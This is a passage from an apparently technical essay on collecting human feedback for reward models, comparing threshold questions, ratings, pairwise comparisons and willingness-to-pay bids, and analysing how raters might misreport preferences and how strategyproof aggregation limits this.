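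PluriHarms tested whether rewording a prompt changes its rating. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the 281 paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and a 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers attribute this difference to surface wording. That is probably right, but a hurried reader could misunderstand the facts and take the second request for ordinary engineering.

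In PluriHarms, filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have used them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

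Filtering by consistency moved the average in one direction, which should not happen if inconsistency were only random noise. But the shift could also come from the scale's upper limit of 100, since someone who gives nearly every prompt a 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering would then favor harsh raters whether or not their judgements were better. The 18.6% shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but it doesn't establish which set of labels is right. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

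### Would another form of question help?

Threshold questions probably wouldn't help with the greeting. If the rater's view of it really varied between 0.1, 0.5 and 1, answers to questions with random thresholds would average 0.53, just as the ratings do. Comparing two greetings would force a choice that means just as little. A "don't know" button would help more than any of these, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding one to surveys changes the results dramatically.

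The reactor prompts are a better case for comparison. Someone who saw both requests side by side would be much more likely to notice that they ask for nearly the same thing. But the usual pairwise comparison shows two answers to one prompt, so the rater wouldn't see both requests together.

When raters understand "helpful" differently, they answer all three kinds of question inconsistently until the developer defines the word. A threshold question can make the definition concrete, for example by asking whether an answer warns about a dangerous drug interaction. This narrows what the rater has to judge, but it also means the developer has already decided what matters.

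A single threshold can also exaggerate instability. If a prompt's average harm rating moves from 45 to 58, a label with a cut-off at 50 flips from not harmful to harmful. With thresholds drawn evenly across the scale, the share of yes answers would rise from 45% to 58%. Some of the flipped labels may reflect modest changes near the boundary, which is a reason to keep the underlying ratings.

### Yes-or-no questions about public goods

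Economists have argued about threshold questions for decades, because governments need to price things that nobody sells, such as a clean coastline. The surveys used for this are called contingent valuation surveys. In an open-ended survey, each household states the most it would pay. In a yes-or-no survey, different households are given different amounts, and each says whether it would vote for a clean-up at that cost. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, a US government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow examined these surveys and in 1993 recommended the yes-or-no form.

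People often decide whether to accept a stated price, but they seldom have to name a price for something like a coastline. A household voting on a stated price also has no reason to vote against its own interests if it expects its vote to count. If an open-ended question asked how much it would pay, it might exaggerate to get the coast cleaned or name a low figure to avoid a large bill.

Yes-or-no surveys usually produce higher values than open-ended ones. Critics attribute this to yes-saying, where people say yes to support a good cause or please the interviewer without considering the amount. Defenders reply that the open-ended figures are too low, because people who are unsure name a cautious amount. The difference between the two results doesn't show which is wrong.

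Yes-saying causes larger errors when the range of amounts is wider. Suppose a clean-up is worth $10 to everyone, but 20% of people say yes to any amount. If the amounts run evenly from $0 to $100, the estimate is 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $10 = $28. If they run to $200, it is $48. A developer who extends the range of thresholds to cover very valuable outputs also increases this error. The remedy is to look at the highest amounts, where almost nobody should say yes.

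Anchoring, in which the stated amount changes what people think the good is worth, has a less obvious effect. Suppose that seeing t moves a person's value v part of the way towards it, by a fraction λ. They then say yes when

(1 − λ)v + λt ≥ t, which simplifies to v ≥ t

So anchoring alone doesn't change the first answer, because it never moves the value past t, but it can change later answers. With v = 0.7 and λ = 0.3, a first question at 0.5 lowers the person's value to 0.64, so they wrongly refuse a follow-up at 0.67. This is another argument against adaptive questions.

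Anchoring distorts people's answers more when they are unsure. If someone has a value of 0.3 and their judgement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, they say yes to a threshold of 0.7 only 2% of the time without anchoring. If the threshold pulls their value halfway towards it, they say yes 16% of the time. At a threshold of 0.1, the same pull lowers their yes rate from 84% to 69%. Their yes rate then depends less on the threshold, as it would if they were guessing.

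The panel recommended giving unsure respondents an explicit option not to answer. Some economists also ask people who say yes how certain they are, and count only the confident ones. This lowers the estimates, but the researcher has to choose how much certainty is enough. A developer could ask the same follow-up after a threshold question, but would also have to choose a cutoff.

### Do people understand BDM?

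Making the truth the best answer helps only if people realise that the truth is their best answer. Späth tested this by giving each of 150 people a virtual object they could keep or offer for sale. Keeping it earned half of them 60 euro cents and the other half 30. They named the lowest price they would accept, and the computer drew a price from 0 to 100 cents. The best asking price was the object's value or one cent more.

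Few people set their asking price at the object's known value. The average asking price was 73 cents for the 60-cent object and 54 cents for the 30-cent one. Späth cites two earlier experiments in which only 16.7% (Cason and Plott) and 7.9% (Bull and colleagues) of people named the known value.

One likely mistake is to think that the seller receives their own asking price, as in an ordinary sale. Someone who believed this would expect to get p with probability (100 − p)/100 and to keep an object worth v otherwise. Their best asking price would be

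p = (100 + v)/2

For the 60-cent object this gives 80 cents, which was the most common price. For the other object it gives 65 cents, but the most common prices were 50 and 60, so the mistake can't fully explain the answers. The stakes were also small, since asking for the average price instead of the best one cost about 1 cent in the first group and 3 cents in the second.

Späth defends BDM on the grounds that people still asked more for the more valuable object. The average prices were 19 cents apart, compared with a true difference of 30 cents. These prices would give a reward model the right order but understate the difference in value by over a third. Späth recommends the method for comparing goods rather than for finding the exact value of one.

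Better instructions may also help. Späth's instructions were deliberately short and had no examples, and people who spent longer reading them were more likely to name the best price. In Burchardi and colleagues' field experiment in Uganda, about 86% of bids were rational. Späth also suggests testing people's understanding with an object of known value. A developer could test raters this way before paying them to judge anything uncertain.

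The yes-or-no version should prevent the asking-price mistake, because the rater accepts or refuses an amount that is already on the screen. A rater who thinks refusing will lead to a better offer could still answer wrongly, so the instructions should say that refusing won't.

### Bids on AI-written text

*Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026) used BDM bids to test whether people would pay for better writing from chatbots. The 117 participants saw answers from four unnamed chatbots to three requests: an explanation of opportunity cost, an email to a manager and advice on choosing a trip. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 on qualities such as clarity and originality, then picked a chatbot and bid up to $15 for premium access to it.

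The average bid was $6.70, and 13% of people bid nothing. Ratings of style hardly predicted the bids. Each extra point for style was associated with a bid 52 cents higher, but the standard error was 65 cents, so the data are compatible with a change between a fall of about 76 cents and a rise of about $1.79. Ratings of clarity, tone and conciseness didn't predict the bids either.

Participants in Karim's study learned the BDM rules, but nobody paid the drawn price or received access because of their bid. The bids are therefore answers to a hypothetical question, and Karim accepts that this may have weakened any link between the amounts and quality.

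Even with real payments, the design would have made a link hard to find. Each person made one bid, so the analysis compares someone who gave their favorite chatbot a 6 with someone else who gave theirs a 5, and those two people may also differ in income, chatbot use and how generously they rate. Participants were also bidding for access to a chatbot rather than for the text they had read. Karim did find a significant link among the 17% who picked ChatGPT, but this was one of several subgroups and had only about 20 people, so the result could easily be chance.

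The result gives reason to doubt that ratings and bids measure the same thing. It doesn't show that people place no value on better writing. A researcher could test whether they do by having each person bid on several outputs of different quality and then carrying out one bid at random.

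## Which kind of answer trains the better reward model?

Developers could settle many of these doubts by training a separate reward model on each kind of answer and comparing them. A fair test is expensive because people have to judge the same outputs using every kind of answer, and only a few teams have run one. Their results depend a good deal on how they measured success.

### The first tests

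In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared training a reward model on scores with training it on pairwise comparisons, using a program that knew the true reward in place of human raters. For comparisons, the program reported which of two short clips had earned more reward. For scores, it reported each clip's total reward, and the reward model learned to predict that total by minimizing squared error. On simulated robots, with 700 answers per run, comparisons worked much better. On Atari games, with about 5,500 answers, neither method was consistently ahead.

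The researchers attributed the robotics result to the wide variation in the size of the rewards. Training with squared error gives the most weight to the largest rewards. A 10% mistake about a reward of 1,000 adds 10,000 to the error, while a 10% mistake about a reward of 10 adds 1. On Atari they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed the problem. Raters who use a scale from 1 to 5 can't produce such extremes either, so the robotics result is weak evidence against human ratings.

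A year later, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) compared ratings with pairwise choices made by people in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen students rated 800 machine translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen compared the same translations in 400 pairs. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of answer, after standardising each rater's numbers. They checked the models' scores against the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human translator's version, a measure that didn't depend on the students' answers. The model trained on ratings ranked the translations more accurately. Using it to train a translation system raised the system's BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by more than one point.

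Careful ratings seem to matter more than plentiful ones. An earlier project failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings that users of a shopping site gave to translated product titles. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that the ratings were unreliable.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both numerical ratings and pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters saw a prompt with two answers and rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which answer was better and by how much, on a six-step scale with no option for a tie. The team trained reward models with 70 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is the percentage of pairs that the model puts in the right order, averaged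 over four categories.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Graded comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Graded comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then graded comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Graded comparisons with scaled loss first, then ratings | 92.2 |
| Ratings first, then pairs made from the same ratings | 92.9 |

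The scaled loss is the Bradley–Terry loss multiplied by the stated strength m. The margin loss puts m inside the logistic function instead:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

The margin loss requires a gap of at least m, although nobody has established that "much better" means 3 in the model's units. If the rater says "much better" and the model scores the preferred response 1 higher, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. Wang and colleagues suspect that such heavy penalties can push a model away from predictions it already had right.

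They conclude that the form of the data doesn't matter much, as long as the loss uses everything the raters said. The difference between 93.0 and 92.7 supports that, since it amounts to about nine pairs in 2,985 if all pairs count equally. But the team saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, so even a gap of a whole point may be partly luck. The training data also differed. The ratings models went through about 10,000 prompts twice, while the comparison models went once through 6,766 pairs, because the team had removed pairs with no overall winner or with wide disagreement. Removing them probably didn't handicap the comparison models, since restoring the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the combined model's score from 93.7 to 92.7.

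Results also varied by type of task, which the averages don't show. Training on winners alone scored highest on maths and coding, at 97.9 against 95.8 for ratings, but did worse on safety (90.5 against 94.6) and on choosing between two fairly good chat answers (80.3 against 84.2).

The combined method works because ratings and comparisons each provide information the other lacks. Raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Pairs made from the ratings can't contain those preferences, and training on such pairs brought no improvement over ratings alone. Starting from a ratings model also means the comparison model doesn't have to learn from scratch what a good answer looks like. The team raised the score to 94.1 by moving the model's parameters further in the direction they had moved during the second stage.

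The combined model's scores, however, no longer correspond to the rating scale. A ratings model gives scores between about 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. On RewardBench answers, the combined and extrapolated model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. A developer who wants to discard every answer below a certain quality should keep the ratings model.

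Training a chatbot with these scores doesn't show which data are better, because other choices, such as the training algorithm, have large effects on the result. Wang and colleagues started with a chatbot that scored 55.7 on Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with a reference model's. They used their best reward model to train it with two different reinforcement-learning algorithms. One raised its score to 58.6 and the other to 85.0. When they instead trained chatbots directly on the comparisons with DPO, the score was 52.9 if they used the strength of preference and 52.8 if they didn't.

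A later matched test favored comparisons. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had professional raters compare pairs of AI-generated videos on visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt, and also rate every video from 1 to 5. They trained small reward models on each type of answer, using increasing portions of the 182,000-pair dataset. Both types of model improved with more data, and the comparison-trained model stayed ahead throughout. The researchers explain this the same way as the NVIDIA team behind HelpSteer2 did, saying that raters can see a difference between two videos even when they would rate each one 3. But they measured accuracy on held-out comparisons, which may have favored the model trained on comparisons.

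### Training on willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum built CardinalPrefs, a dataset of more than 25,000 judgements, by asking raters to rank two answers and state the most they would happily spend to get the better one. This took an estimated 6–10% longer than only choosing. Some raters gave amounts in money, and others gave values relative to a reference improvement that counted as 1. The dataset mixes the two, and the team divided each rater's values by their standard deviation to put them on one scale.

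The amounts were hypothetical, so BDM's guarantee of truthfulness doesn't apply. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing research in which hypothetical amounts weren't very different from real ones, though the analysis that Lusk and colleagues cite found that people exaggerated about threefold on average. The raters were paid roughly $15 an hour, with bonuses for accuracy "as measured by congruence", which seems to mean agreement with other raters and so would reward guessing what others will say. On a small set that several raters judged, congruence was about 67%.

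The team's squared-error objective fits the gap between two rewards to the stated amount w. For the experiments they used a version that trains the chatbot directly, which they call cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO). If π is the chatbot's probability of giving an answer and π_ref the original chatbot's, then

loss = (β · log[π(better)/π_ref(better)] − β · log[π(worse)/π_ref(worse)] − w)²

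where β sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its original behavior. Ordinary DPO puts the same difference of logarithms into the Bradley–Terry loss and ignores w. All three experiments compare CDPO with DPO, so they test what the amounts add to a chatbot's training, and no separate reward model learned from them.

**A choice between two chatbots.** In the first experiment, two chatbots differed on only three prompts. Raters chose the better answer to each prompt, stated an amount, and then said which chatbot they preferred overall. Training adjusted one number θ, the share of the first chatbot in a mixture of the two. If each chatbot always gives the same answer to a prompt, the CDPO loss is smallest when

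β · log(θ/(1 − θ)) = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/3

with a minus sign on the amounts for prompts where the second chatbot is better. CDPO therefore favors the chatbot with the larger total, and DPO favors the one with more wins. Across 401 cases, CDPO picked the chatbot that the rater preferred 90.27% of the time, and DPO 83.29%. They disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. (These add up to more than 100% because either pick counted as right if the rater had no overall preference.)

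This is direct evidence that amounts help with the trade-offs that plain comparisons can't resolve. But the test was favorable to amounts, because the people who stated them also chose the chatbot and could have added up their own numbers. The team had also piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

**Simulated preferences.** The second experiment replaced raters with a reward model that the team had fine-tuned on CardinalPrefs. It labeled pairs of answers with the exact gap between their scores for CDPO, and with only the winner for DPO. The team trained a seven-billion-parameter chatbot on each set of labels. By the same reward model's scores, CDPO's average gain over the original chatbot was 50% higher than DPO's. CDPO was also better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after more than 14,000. The researchers infer that amounts would be worth collecting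 even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many amounts as choices. The ratio they measured was closer to a seventh, and real amounts contain errors that these labels didn't have. The choices were free of errors too, which removed the noise needed to infer the size of a gap with the Bradley–Terry model.

**Real preferences.** The third experiment trained the same chatbot on CardinalPrefs itself.

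| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. CDPO gets hardly any more pairs right overall, but it does better on those that matter and worse on style, because small amounts give style little weight in training. The effects are small, though, and the researchers report no margins of error. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the difference in win rates amounts to about ten prompts, which could easily be chance. The style figures could come from as few as nine pairs, with DPO getting six right and CDPO five.

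The results also depend heavily on β. At β = 0.01, DPO favored the preferred answer 50% of the time and CDPO 65%. At 0.25, both did so 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing. CDPO still did better than DPO on the two weighted measures at every setting the team tried. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

### Yes-or-no labels on single answers

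Thumbs up and thumbs down are the easiest yes-or-no labels to collect. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains a chatbot on them directly. Let r be log(π/π_ref) for an answer, which says how much more likely training has made it, and let z be the average of r over the chatbot's own answers. Leaving out the weights that developers can put on each kind of label, the loss is

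thumbs up: 1 − σ(β(r − z))

thumbs down: 1 − σ(β(z − r))

Training raises the probability of liked answers by more than the average shift and lowers that of disliked ones. The logistic curve is flat at both ends, so an answer has little effect on training when the model's score for it strongly contradicts its label. This is useful if the label was a mistake, but harmful if the answer was hard to learn.

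Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But much of their data came from comparisons, in which they labeled the preferred answer as liked and the other as disliked. If both answers about ibuprofen are dangerous, the less dangerous one is still labeled as liked. Thumbs up or down that people give to single answers avoid this problem but, like the hearts on Meta's chatbot, depend on each person's own unknown standard.

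Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, state the standard for each judgement. Each example of their Binary Flexible Feedback consists of a prompt, an answer, a principle such as "accuracy of information", and a yes or no for whether the answer meets it. They couldn't find such data, so they made it from more than 7,000 people's written comments on pairs of answers. A language model read each comment, listed the principles it mentioned, quoted the supporting words and marked each principle as met, unmet or partly met. The team dropped the partly met principles and kept only those on which all the raters of an answer had made a similar point. About 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles remained. Three volunteers checked 126 examples, and their majority agreed with the extracted label in 88.9% of them.

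The reward model takes the prompt, the answer and a principle as input, and its score is log P(yes) − log P(no). The team compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons of the same answers.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Many principles | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Many principles in training, only accuracy in the test | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| One principle, helpfulness, throughout | 79.9 | 71.4 |
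| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |

Both tests consist of pairs. RM-Bench has easy and hard pairs, and the whole advantage came from the hard ones. The comparison-trained model led 89.2 to 85.5 on easy pairs but trailed 64.2 to 80.5 on hard ones.

In the first row, the researchers gave the model a principle suited to each category of the test but gave the Bradley–Terry model no such hint, so the row doesn't test yes-or-no labels alone. The third row is closer to a threshold question with one fixed threshold. There, an answer counts as a yes if all three raters called it at least mostly helpful, and as a no if all three rated it lower. It beats comparisons by 1.4 points on one test and 2.5 on the other, so most of the larger gains came from naming the principles. The raters also wrote whole paragraphs, and nobody has shown that people who only clicked yes or no would provide labels as good.

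In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had raters mark 250,000 AI-generated videos as pass or fail on criteria such as obeying the laws of physics. The team then paired passes with fails, even across prompts, and added pairs of two passes labeled as ties. A reward model trained on these pairs was 78.48% accurate, compared with 75.99% for one that classified each video as pass or fail. The way a developer uses raters' answers can therefore matter about as much as the type of question they ask.

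### A fixed standard or a random threshold?

All of these yes-or-no labels use a fixed standard. A reward model trained on them learns how likely an answer is to pass, and *RLBFF* uses the log odds of passing as the score. Suppose a plain answer about ibuprofen just meets the standard for accuracy, and the model gives it a 99% chance of passing. A much better answer has an unusual structure, and the model gives it only a 90% chance. The plain answer scores 4.6 and the better one 2.2.

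None of these datasets used thresholds drawn uniformly at random. With such thresholds, an answer's average label would equal its value, so the labels would put the two answers in the right order and show the distance between them.

Asking about many principles recovers some information about how far apart two answers are in quality, because a better answer usually satisfies more of them. But a simple count gives a missing warning about kidney damage the same weight as a repeated sentence. A developer can set the weights by hand, but that means deciding how much each fault matters without asking the raters. *SoliReward* instead assumes that all passing videos are equally good and treats pairs of them as ties.

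### Do tests on pairs favor models trained on pairs?

*RewardBench* (2024) describes its test set as trios of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and most of the results above come from tests of this kind. These tests match comparison training almost exactly, because the Bradley–Terry loss falls when the better answer to a prompt gets the higher score, and the tests count how often that happens. Squared error on ratings also penalizes errors that don't change which answer scores higher.

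Suppose two answers deserve ratings of 80 and 78. One reward model scores them 60 and 58, which puts them in the right order but is 20 points too low on both. Another scores them 78.5 and 79.5, which is only 1.5 points off on each but reverses the order. Training on ratings favors the second model, while a test on pairs favors the first. The pair test picks the right model only if the developer needs just the order.

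Pair tests may also reward the same biases that raters showed in the training data. If raters give formatting more weight when they see two answers side by side, a model trained on comparisons will learn to do the same, and a test made from comparisons will count that as correct. Kreutzer and colleagues avoided this by testing against human translations, and ratings did better there. That is only one small study of translation, but the video comparison had no check of this kind.

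*IsoVRBench* (2026) found a similar problem in VideoReward, the comparison-trained model from that video study. VideoReward had learned its training data's ranking of video generators. On a different benchmark, people preferred videos from Sora, a generator that wasn't in the training data, in 61.9% of its comparisons, but VideoReward's scores implied only 47.9%. A model trained on ratings of the same videos could make the same mistake, so the problem isn't specific to comparisons. But relying on the learned ranking will raise a model's score on a test that uses generators from the training data.

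Even researchers who collect ratings often reduce them to pairs. *TIGER* (2026) trains reward models on individual researchers' ratings of 2,000 research ideas each, then reports the share of pairs the models put in the right order. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) converts scientists' ratings of hypotheses into pairs before training and excludes pairs with equal ratings from its test. These pairs record which item was rated higher but not by how much, so neither result can show whether the size of the difference was useful.

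Every pair in these tests counts equally, too, which would have hidden most of CDPO's advantage on CardinalPrefs.

Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can also train very different systems. Lian and colleagues compared versions of their model trained with and without the tie pairs. Accuracy was 78.27% with them and 77.63% without, but video generators trained on the two versions scored 0.33 and 0.17 for motion quality, as measured by a separate model. Adding a pass-or-fail classification loss left accuracy at 78.32% but cut motion quality to 0.12. The researchers attribute the lower motion quality to a smaller gap between the scores of good and bad videos. That can't be the whole explanation, because the generator's training divides scores by their standard deviation, which cancels a uniform shrinking of the gaps.

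The bias shouldn't be exaggerated. Ratings did as well as graded comparisons on RewardBench, a test that should have favored comparisons. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) checked reward models for robots against human ratings, and found that the models' pairwise judgements correlated with people's at 0.55, while their scores of single recordings correlated at 0.42. This finding is about the format of the models' answers, not the raters', but it suggests that comparing has advantages that don't come from testing on pairs.

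### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reward model trained on threshold answers with real stakes. Karim used BDM with AI-written text, but the bids were hypothetical and weren't used to train a reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists other ways to bring incentives into human feedback, none of which uses a random threshold. They include training rules that raters can't manipulate and payments based on how one rater's answers relate to another's.

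The experiment would be fairly easy to run on questions about medicines, where experts can establish how good an answer is. A panel of pharmacists would follow written guidelines to score all the test answers and a secret sample of the training answers from 0 to 1. The researchers would then randomly assign raters to six groups, each combining threshold questions, numerical ratings or pairwise comparisons with either a flat fee or real stakes. Comparing only a paid threshold group with an unpaid ratings group would not show whether the question or the money had made the difference.

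Raters in the paid groups would have a chance to win a prize each time they judged secretly scored answers. A rater who said yes would win with probability equal to the panel's score, and one who said no would win with probability t. A rater who gave a numerical rating would be more likely to win the smaller the rating's squared error, and one who compared two answers would win if the comparison matched the panel's order.

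The thresholds should be spread evenly from 0 to 1 and shouldn't depend on earlier replies, since Echenique and Prasad showed that the usual way of paying for adaptive questions rewards exaggeration. All raters should also have access to a drug-interaction database, because Camara and colleagues showed that honest reports can share a mistake when finding out the truth takes too much effort. Without the database, the experiment would measure how much raters know about ibuprofen.

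Each group should get the same total working time rather than the same number of answers. If the true values are spread evenly, a threshold answer has an average variance of 1/6 (about 0.17). A rating that is typically off by a quarter of the scale has a variance of 1/16 (about 0.06), so threshold questions need about 2.7 times as many answers for the same precision. But raters spend most of their time reading, and once they have read a response, they can answer several threshold questions quickly. With three independent thresholds per reading, the variance falls to about 0.10. It can't fall below the rating's 0.06 however many thresholds the rater sees, because the same misreading affects every answer.

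The researchers would train the same base model on each group's data and test each resulting reward model in four ways: how close its scores are to the panel's, how often it ranks two answers to the same prompt correctly, how often it picks the better of two chatbots when each is better on some prompts, and how good a chatbot becomes when trained on its scores. Before the first test, the comparison-trained models would need a few panel scores to set the level and unit of their own scores. The last test should use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm for all six reward models, because the choice of algorithm mattered so much for HelpSteer2.

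If paid threshold questions beat unpaid ones but only equal paid ratings, a developer might as well keep the slider and pay raters for accuracy. If paid threshold questions beat paid ratings on the first and third tests but not on the second, that would be the clearest evidence yet that pair accuracy does not capture the benefit of random thresholds.

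## What changes when many raters' answers train one model?

Under BDM, a rater does best by answering truthfully if the answer affects only whether they receive the output or the amount t. But developers pool many raters' answers to train one model, and some raters care what that model will say. A supplement seller who judges health answers, for example, has a reason to misreport their preferences to make the model favor supplements, whether the question asks for a threshold, a rating or a comparison.

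### Averages reward exaggeration

Suppose three raters score an answer from 0 to 1 and the developer takes the average. One rater wants the final score to be 0.6, and the other two report 0.3 and 0.5. An honest 0.6 gives an average of 0.47. To get what they want, the rater needs a report m that satisfies

(0.3 + 0.5 + m)/3 = 0.6, so m = 1

The rater's best report is therefore the top of the scale. If the other two raters wanted 0.3 and 0.5 and also reported strategically, the three reports would settle at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the 0 and the 1 would no longer measure what those raters think.

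The median removes this incentive. The median of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 is 0.5, and it stays there if the highest rater reports 1. If a rater's false report moves the median at all, it moves it away from their true rating, so nobody gains by lying. But the median ignores how far away the other ratings are. If two raters impressed by a dangerous medical answer give it 0.8 and a pharmacist gives it 0, the mean is 0.53 but the median is 0.8.

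### Do threshold answers stay truthful?

They don't if the rater cares about the final score and the developer averages the labels. Suppose n raters judge an output, the top of the threshold scale is worth S dollars, and raising the final score from 0 to 1 would be worth G dollars to one of them. A false yes adds 1/n to the average label, which is worth G/n to that rater. It costs S(t − v), the usual BDM penalty. The rater therefore says yes up to

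t = v + G/(nS)

With G = $5, S = $10 and five raters, the rater overstates the value by 0.1. If the developer pays out on only one question in a hundred, the expected stake falls to 10 cents and this rater says yes to every question. With 1,000 raters and the same 10-cent stake, the overstatement falls to 0.05 because each answer has less influence. But if all 1,000 raters have the same interest, they all overstate by 0.05, so their average is also 0.05 too high.

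A developer who records the thresholds can score each output by the raters' median value. If many raters answer at each threshold and the majority decides whether the output passes, the highest threshold it passes is the median value. A rater who wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own value then has no reason to lie, even without payment.

### Steering a model with comparisons

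*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how raters can gain by misreporting comparisons. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying, whatever the others report. In one of the paper's examples, restated here for chatbot answers, one rater cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth. The developer estimates each rater's values from comparisons and picks the answer with the higher total estimated value.

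| | Accuracy | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The accuracy rater lies by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy. The developer then picks answer 2, and the rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. In a direct comparison of these two answers, the rater only has to exaggerate their preference for answer 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest accuracy rater picks answer 2 about 56% of the time, and a lying one picks it 68% of the time.

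A single rater can do much more damage than this. Suppose nobody cares about emoji, and all but one of the raters mildly prefer an accurate answer to one that is full of emoji and useless to them. The remaining rater, who likes the emoji-filled answer very slightly, can claim to love emoji, and that one strong claim can outweigh all the mild preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that one such rater can leave the group with a nearly worthless result.

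They also proved that a strategyproof method, one that prevents all such lies, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value for k raters in the worst case. Suppose ten raters each have a different favorite, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and there is also a compromise worth nearly 1 to everybody. The compromise has a total value of nearly 10, and each favorite has a total of about 1. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, a strategyproof rule that picks among three or more outcomes without using chance must always follow one fixed voter, so it would miss the compromise. A version of the theorem for rules that use chance leads to the same limit.

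The researchers avoid this result by assuming that the chatbot can adjust each quality of its answers independently. Raters can then disagree about whether warmer answers are better, but the chatbot can make its answers warmer without making them less accurate. The researchers' method has four steps.

1. Estimate how much each rater values each quality, using only that rater's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible values around each estimate.
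3. For each quality, take the median across raters, for every combination of plausible values.
4. Choose the chatbot that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

If the developer could observe the raters' values directly, the truth would always be best. Comparisons provide only noisy estimates, however. Suppose a rater likes warmth slightly, with a true weight of 0.05, but a run of unlucky choices produces an estimate of −0.02. The rater now counts as opposed to warmth and may tip the median the wrong way. Exaggerating a little would have kept the estimate positive. The guarantee is therefore approximate: apart from constants and logarithms, a rater can gain at most

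κ · √(d/n)

where d is the number of qualities, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when those comparisons say little about some of the ways the chatbot could behave. Halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons.

The resulting chatbot falls short of the best one by at most about √(d/k) + k·√(d/n), with the second term again multiplied by a measure of coverage. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant, which is eight times as many in total.

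The first term also relies on the median of the raters' weights approaching the mean as the group grows, which holds if the weights are spread symmetrically. If 70% of raters slightly dislike drug warnings, with a weight of −0.1, and 30% badly need them, with a weight of 1, the mean is 0.23. The median stays at −0.1 however many raters take part, so the chatbot would leave the warnings out.

### When pooled comparisons act as a vote

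Ordinary pooled comparisons can be strategyproof under other assumptions. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider raters who always choose the answer they prefer. Pooled training then works like a separate vote on each pair. If 70% of raters choose answer A, the trained chatbot has the same average effect on people as one that gives A 70% of the time. Raters have one vote on each pair and can't add weight to it by exaggerating, so a false vote only makes the answer they like less more likely.

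This result holds only if values are linear in known features and the training pairs match those the chatbot will face. The chatbot must also preserve the split in opinion, which it won't do if a developer trains it to give the highest-scoring answer every time.

Voting also doesn't account for how much people care. A large majority with a weak preference can defeat a few people with a strong one, and Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the resulting loss has no limit in the worst case. They found only a limited loss in four real datasets, including the preferences of 2,387 people from Community Alignment, but some of those people would have been worse off than with a chatbot that chose at random.

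*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method designed to give groups influence in proportion to their size. The method isn't fully strategyproof, but it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

### Charging raters for their effect on others

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments allow raters to express strong preferences but make them pay for the consequences. The charge for rater i is

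(the others' total value if i had not taken part) − (the others' total value under the actual choice)

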